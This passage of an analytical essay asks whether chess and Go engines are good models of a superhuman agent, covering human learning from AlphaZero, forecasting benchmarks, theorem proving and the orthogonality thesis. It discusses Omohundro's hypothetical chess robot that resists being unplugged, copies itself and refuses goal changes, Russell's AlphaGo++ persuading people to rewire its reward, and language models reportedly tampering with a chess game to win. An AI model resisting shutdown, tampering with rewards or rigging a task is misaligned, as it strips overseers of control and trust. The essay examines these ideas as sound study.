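Some of the teaching clearly failed, as with a concept that involved playing for space while a pawn behind. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not the whole plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra pawn. AlphaZero's evaluation took into account that the rook would be badly placed there. Schut and colleagues think people may need more examples to learn this concept, or may simply find it hard.

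### What Go players learned from engines

The AlphaZero experiment had only four players and 13 concepts, but thousands of Go professionals have been studying with engines since 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They scored each move by how much it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move chosen by the Go engine KataGo. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

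The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse. New moves improved by 1.11 points over the same period, and other moves by 0.60.

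Shin and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that professionals had memorised KataGo's moves. The 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved. So had moves made just after an opponent left KataGo's preferred path, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games have reached a sequence new to the database by move 21.

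These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. Whatever the players learned must have been general enough to fit positions they had never seen, though the tests do not show that the players can explain why the engine's moves are good.

Comparing play before and after 2016 cannot prove that engines caused the improvement, but other evidence also suggests that they did. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly while their peers did. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an engine like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, when such an engine became public.

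The results in chess are less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games involving the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors of each year from 1985 to 2021. They found steady improvement over most of the period, but the new neural engines had no significant effect on the best players. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, so these engines may have changed how top players play without making their moves more accurate.

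Chess players had been training with very strong engines since the late 1990s, while Go professionals had nothing comparable until 2017 and so had more to gain. The chess data also end in 2021, only three years after Leela Chess Zero became available. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that four grandmasters' gains on a set of puzzles would carry over to their tournament games.

Engines may soon become easier to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now explain their choices in English, so players may no longer have to infer an idea from a few examples. But a fluent explanation can be wrong about why a move works, as human commentary often is. Researchers would have to check it by testing players on new positions, as Schut and colleagues did.

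### From fragments to a grasp of the agent

The grandmasters' results are better evidence of understanding than the commentary on AlphaGo's move 37, because the grandmasters had to find moves that nobody had shown them. For some concepts, they seem to have reached the third level of understanding, where they can find such moves themselves, at least occasionally.

It is less clear that the grandmasters came to understand AlphaZero. A player who mastered all 13 concepts would still lose to it nearly every time. AlphaZero is strong partly because it has many such concepts and can judge which of them matters most in a given position. Schut and colleagues suspect that this judgement is where it differs most from people. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that steer them away from some good moves. AlphaZero was never taught such rules. If the difference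 is mainly in how AlphaZero weighs its concepts, teaching them one at a time will leave out much of what makes it stronger.

People's understanding of stronger human players is just as incomplete as the grandmasters' understanding of AlphaZero. A club player who has studied Kasparov's games can occasionally use one of Kasparov's favorite plans but can't weigh it as he did. By the same standard, the grandmasters have a partial but positive conception of AlphaZero as a chess player.

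The study by Schut and colleagues does not show whether people could learn most of what AlphaZero knows or only a small part of it. The researchers deliberately chose concepts that a learner could pick up quickly, so their sample favored the easy ones. They also searched only for concepts that a single direction in the network can represent, and they say that others may exist. The share of concepts they discarded, 97.6%, does not measure how much people would be unable to learn, because it includes ideas that everybody knows and patterns that occur only once.

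The study is evidence against applying Vinge's goldfish comparison to chess engines. The grandmasters improved after an hour, while no amount of teaching would help a goldfish. One of them said that AlphaZero's quiet pawn move was strong but still within "[the] human perspective". For the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that the grandmasters could learn, they differ from the engine in degree.

Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as one source of superhuman play but set it aside because nobody can pass it on to a person. The difference in calculation is also one of degree, since a grandmaster with enough time could check any one of AlphaZero's lines. As with Samuel's checkers program, though, that doesn't help during a game.

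Whether a concept is teachable also depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues chose some of the strongest players in the world because they expected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. An average club player might have gained nothing from the same hour of study. By the same reasoning, even grandmasters might be able to learn little from a machine much further ahead of them than AlphaZero is.

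## What the board leaves out

A person who understood every move AlphaZero ever played would understand only how a chess player works. The argument from game engines also depends on that understanding carrying over to general agents, and a board differs from the world in ways that might prevent this. Some differences only limit what people can learn from the engine, which remains a real case of a smarter agent. Others weaken the example, because they suggest that a smarter agent in the world would have to be smart in a different way.

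### Complete rules and a visible board

A game engine has the complete rules from the start. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes AlphaGo's knowledge of them as two pieces of ordinary code, one that lists the legal moves and one that decides whether somebody has won. If a programmer replaced the goal with visiting a planet that orbits Proxima Centauri, AlphaGo would search billions of sequences of Go moves for one that leads there. It could not inspect its own code and conclude that no such sequence exists. Russell says that AlphaZero's method works only for two-player games with known rules, separate moves and nothing hidden, and would not work at all for driving, teaching or running a government.

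That severely restricts engines, but a machine can outdo people without being given the rules. Russell also describes DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. It started with no notion of objects or motion, and learned to play most of the games better than a professional. So having the complete rules only limits engines as an example, because they cannot illustrate the work of discovering the rules, which is a large part of science.

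Both players in a chess game can also see the whole board, while people outside games usually have to act without all the facts. Programs can beat people when information is hidden too, and have beaten top professionals at poker. But the open board makes it easier to conceive of a smarter mind. Stockfish and its opponent have the same information about the position, so when Stockfish finds a better move, the difference must lie in what each could do with that information. Outside games, an agent might beat people because it had read more documents, and an onlooker would struggle to tell this from better thinking.

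### Unlimited practice

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and a lost game did no harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this kind of practice with the development of self-driving cars in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Cars also improve in a loop, because better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But safety limited how much engineers could expand each round, so the process took more than two decades, while AlphaZero needed a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever an AI system has to learn by experimenting on people or institutions, as in drug trials and economic policy.

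An engine also practices the same game it plays for real. Elsewhere, practice can differ from the real task without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in warning a doctor who doesn't yet suspect anything.

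This difference weakens the example, because learning from little experience is part of intelligence. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to do well any task that people can do well. Engines do not learn quickly, and KataGo's network could lose to the same ring attack game after game. Anyone who uses AlphaZero to picture a superior mind is picturing one that became superior through more practice than any person could have. Where practice is slow and expensive, a smarter agent would have to learn more from each experience. Many copies of an agent could pool what they learned, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten and may refuse to share sensitive data.

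### A result that everyone accepts

Games end, and the rules determine who won. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), games are useful for research because this lets anyone see which methods work best. Tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not come with a score.

Outside games, it is harder to establish that an agent is smarter than people. A chess rating measures how well somebody plays chess, but other tests may not measure the skill that matters. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence of how well it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject. Much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer, and good lawyers can disagree about which strategy was best.

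The score also makes it safe for AlphaGo to maximise its probability of winning and ignore everything else. Russell considers a traveller who tries to maximise the probability of catching a flight. The best plan might be to leave home days early with an armed escort and several backup means of transport. Most people would think this foolish, because the traveller presumably cares about other things too. AlphaGo gives up nothing that counts when it settles for a half-point win. In *If We Succeed*, Russell argues that people can fully specify an objective for a simulated Go board but have very little chance of doing so for the real world.

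Bostrom's sand-counter mostly avoids this difficulty, because a count of sand grains, like a count of calculated digits of pi, is as definite a score as the result of a chess game. Russell worries about the goals people would want a machine to pursue, which are much harder to write down. Because games have clear results, game-playing systems are examples only of agents with simple goals, which are the agents that make the orthogonality thesis surprising.

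Unlike a game of chess, the calculation of pi never ends. An agent devoted to it could always use more time and more computers, provided that it could represent time and computers.

### From a chess engine to a chess robot

According to Russell, AlphaGo's world consists of the 361 points of the Go board, each empty, black or white. AlphaGo has no representation of the computer it runs on, the code that decides whether it has won, or an opponent who might be tired or nervous. Russell writes that when every move would lose against perfect play, AlphaGo chooses more or less at random, while a human player would look for the move most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake.

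The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess player without these restrictions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he warned that unless people designed it very carefully, a chess robot would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players and derives these behaviors from that goal.

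Suppose the robot plays ten games a day, wins nine of them and should last another 1,000 days, so its expected total is 9,000 more wins. A 20% chance that a roboticist will unplug it tonight lowers that total by 1,800. If it spent today disabling the switch instead of playing, it would win nine fewer games. Nothing in its goal counts against doing so, or against harming the roboticist.

AlphaZero's goal covers only the current game. Unplugging it after checkmate would not affect that goal, so even an AlphaZero that knew all about power cables would have no reason to object. Omohundro's robot therefore has a different goal from a chess engine's, although people would describe both goals as winning at chess. The robot also needs a great deal of knowledge unrelated to chess.

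| What the robot does | What it has to represent |
|---|---|
| Stops the roboticist from unplugging it | Its need for electricity, and what the roboticist plans to do |
| Copies itself onto other machines | Its own program, and computers that could run it |
| Robs banks to pay for chess tutors | Money, and people who could teach it something |
| Refuses to play checkers as well | Its own goal, and how a new one would change what it does |

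Jan Broersen objects that a search through chess positions would never arrive at any of these plans. In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post for the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, he argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the set of options its designers gave it. Checkmate is a feature of chess positions, and robbing a bank is not a chess move, so more computing power could not lead a chess program to pursue checkmate by robbing banks. One could give the program options outside chess, but Broersen says that this begs the question. If people taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, they could hardly be surprised when it killed its opponent.

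Broersen is right that a faster processor would not make a chess engine like Stockfish dangerous. But with his drone example, he concedes much of what Omohundro needs for his argument. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues its goal by taking actions in the world, so his robot has options beyond chess moves from the beginning. Both men expect a machine with those options and a simple goal to do harm. They differ mainly over whether an ordinary chess program is already such a machine.

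Broersen also doubts that anyone could make sense of a completely general set of options, since it would be infinite in so many ways. That may be so, but a system can have options outside a game without having every possible option. For example, language models told to beat a strong chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game.

Knowledge of the world can also make a goal ambiguous. Russell imagines a more intelligent version of AlphaGo, called AlphaGo++. It would notice that it can't explain much from the Go board alone, such as where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would learn about its computer and then about the people outside. It would then persuade them to reprogram it so that it always received +1, the reward for a win. Omohundro describes the same problem in a robot whose goal is to increase the number in the register that counts its wins. The robot could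 change the number without winning. He adds that a robot whose goal was to win actual games would not have this problem.

For AlphaGo as it exists, winning a game and receiving +1 always go together, so nobody has to decide which is the goal. Only an agent that can affect the machine that keeps the score could get one without the other. This difference weakens the example more than the others do. People who try to imagine a general agent by starting from Stockfish have to add self-knowledge and an interest in the future, and they also have to choose whether its goal is to win or to receive the reward, none of which they can learn by studying Stockfish's moves.

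### How much room there is above human skill

Chess leaves a lot of room above the best human players, and the top engines are rated roughly 800 points higher than Magnus Carlsen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes games misleading examples. In their view, machines beat people at chess because people are slow, and most tasks in the world do not require fast calculation. They also argue that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They call the error that nobody can remove "irreducible error".

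As one test case, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple tools. As another, they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

A common way of scoring forecasts shows how irreducible error works. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

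p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster can reduce only the part of the expected Brier score that comes from the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For an event with a 70% chance, someone who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has 0.22, where lower is better. A superhuman forecaster could therefore improve on the second person by only 0.01.

However, the 70% may partly reflect what people don't know. Suppose events of this kind come in two types that nobody has learned to tell apart. Two-thirds of them have a 95% chance of happening, and the rest have a 20% chance, which averages out at 70%. A forecaster who could tell the types apart would have an expected score of about 0.085, less than half the supposedly irreducible error. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that people cannot judge how random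 the world is from their present understanding of it.

The reply also compares their argument with what people used to say about chess. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match by only 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and maintained until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

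This history shows that people can badly underestimate how far their performance can be surpassed. It does not show that other tasks have as much room for improvement as chess, and tic-tac-toe has none. Protein structure prediction is a better example for the reply. Accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Researchers were already using computers for these predictions, so even people with software were far below what was possible.

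Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people now have AlphaFold too, since they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them. The reply objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people who use it. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person paired with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, and it would be strange to credit that person with the engine's skill.

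Speed is also a poor explanation of why engines win, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 while evaluating far fewer positions. Speed did matter in training, because AlphaZero learned to judge positions from millions of fast games. But it then judged positions better than people do, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not normally class that skill as rapid calculation.

### Forecasting and persuasion in 2026

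AI forecasting improved sharply within about a year. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often need judgement about a single unusual event.

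In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts dated from 2024, were seldom updated, and came from people working mostly alone, although teams generally do better. The company also suspected that some systems were repeating market prices, since the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. In a Financial Times test on US interest rates, an AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its own comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

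The forecasting platform Metaculus uses new human forecasts in each competition. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Competition | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
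| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest competition is far too small to show that they are better than the bots. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

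Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that people and AI systems both enter. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten spots. He works with a company that makes one of these systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers it settled that AI is at least as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary questions. He thinks researchers should now test how far this extends to harder kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

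Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and matching them does not clearly refute that. The bots may have reached the limit set by irreducible error, or they may be passing the human level as they improve, as chess engines did around the turn of the century. The next few competitions should help show which explanation is right. If it is the first, the bots' score will stay near zero even as the models behind them improve.

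The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, adapting its arguments to each opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised earlier tests on these grounds, because some asked people only whether they believed a claim and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which are serious warnings about harm but do not show that AI is more persuasive than people, because they include no comparison with human persuaders.

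If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, an agent far more intelligent than people might still predict elections no better than a good human team. People could then infer less from the size of a game engine's lead over human players. But a superior agent would be no harder to conceive, as long as other important tasks left more room to outperform people.

### AI systems that prove theorems

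Mathematics seems to be one of those tasks. In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. De Neufville thinks solving important open problems answered doubts about whether language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

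Language models have a broader range of abilities than game-playing systems, which makes them better examples of a smarter agent in that respect. A language model that can find a proof can usually also write a program or summarise a contract, while the copy of AlphaZero that plays chess cannot play Go.

People can also understand more of what theorem-proving systems produce. A proof sets out the whole reason why a theorem is true, so a mathematician who checks every step has followed the reasoning. Professional Go players have no comparable explanation for AlphaGo's shoulder hit in its second game against Lee Sedol. The student who imagined a better mathematician was imagining another person. The new proofs go further because no person had found them, yet people can still check them.

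Yet a mathematical proof has many of the features of a board game. The rules of inference are fully specified, all the premises are on the page, and a computer can check a formal proof repeatedly and return a definite verdict. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about tasks with hidden facts or disputed aims than the breadth of these systems might suggest. It is also harder to measure than success in chess, because a system that has settled one famous problem may get nowhere with the next, while Stockfish beats people consistently.

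A language model's goals are much harder to state than AlphaZero's, which is written in a few lines of code. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on many tasks with different measures of success. When it proves a theorem, proving that theorem is a goal somebody gave it for that task. It might also pursue a more general goal across all its tasks, but that goal isn't written in any line of code.

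A theorem-proving system is a better example of superior intelligence than a game-playing engine, which is a better example of a fixed goal. Bostrom's sand-counter would have to combine both in a single agent. Having a good example of each is progress, but Benardete's grim reapers show that things people can easily imagine separately may not be possible together.

### Skill, goals and reflection

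Chess engines provide some evidence for the orthogonality thesis. A programmer can make the same search try to lose instead of win, and AlphaZero's training method produced skilled players of ten versions of chess. Becoming more skilled did not push any of these programs towards a different goal.

AlphaZero's training method can be used for many goals, but the trained program would have to train again if its goal changed. A person's knowledge is more flexible. Someone who knows a coastline well could use that knowledge to smuggle goods or to catch smugglers. A general agent would presumably have a lot of knowledge like this, and AlphaZero has very little. Engines are therefore a better example of how one method can serve many goals than of how one mind could.

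The range of goals is also narrow. AlphaGo could not try to travel to Proxima Centauri or count sand, even badly, because it cannot represent either goal. At most, engines show that skill does not favour one goal over another among the goals a system can represent. That does not establish that a system could have nearly any goal it is intelligent enough to represent.

Critics of the thesis, such as Müller and Cannon, mainly doubt that a generally intelligent agent would keep a foolish goal after reflecting on it. An engine like Stockfish cannot test this claim, because programmers set its goal of checkmate by hand and no part of the program can reconsider it. A critic can therefore accept everything people have observed about engines and still hold this objection.

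Omohundro argues that an agent able to examine its goals would usually protect them, and would do so more carefully if it understood itself better. Suppose someone offers to change the chess robot so that it values checkers as much as chess. If it then divided its time equally between them, its expected chess wins would fall from 9,000 to 4,500. The robot would judge the offer by its present goal, which gives checkers no value, and refuse. Omohundro allows that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goal, and that one facing destruction might accept a new goal that preserved part of the old one.

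The critics can reply that this assumes what they deny. Omohundro's robot considers only how much chess it would win, but a mind capable of real reflection could also ask whether winning at chess deserved so much effort. A defender of the thesis would ask what standard it would use to decide. If that standard is already among the robot's goals, chess was never its only final goal. If it isn't, the robot could understand the criticism perfectly and have no reason to act on it. The critics think that recognising a goal as worthless can be enough to make an agent give it up, while their opponents think the agent must always have some other desire that motivates it to do so.

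Philosophers debated whether reflection would lead an intelligent agent to change its goals long before chess programs existed, and game results can't settle the question. A useful test would need a system that can understand an argument against its goal and is able to change that goal. Language models are more relevant here than Stockfish because they can at least discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing. But their goals are hard to state, so it would be hard to tell whether reflection had changed them.
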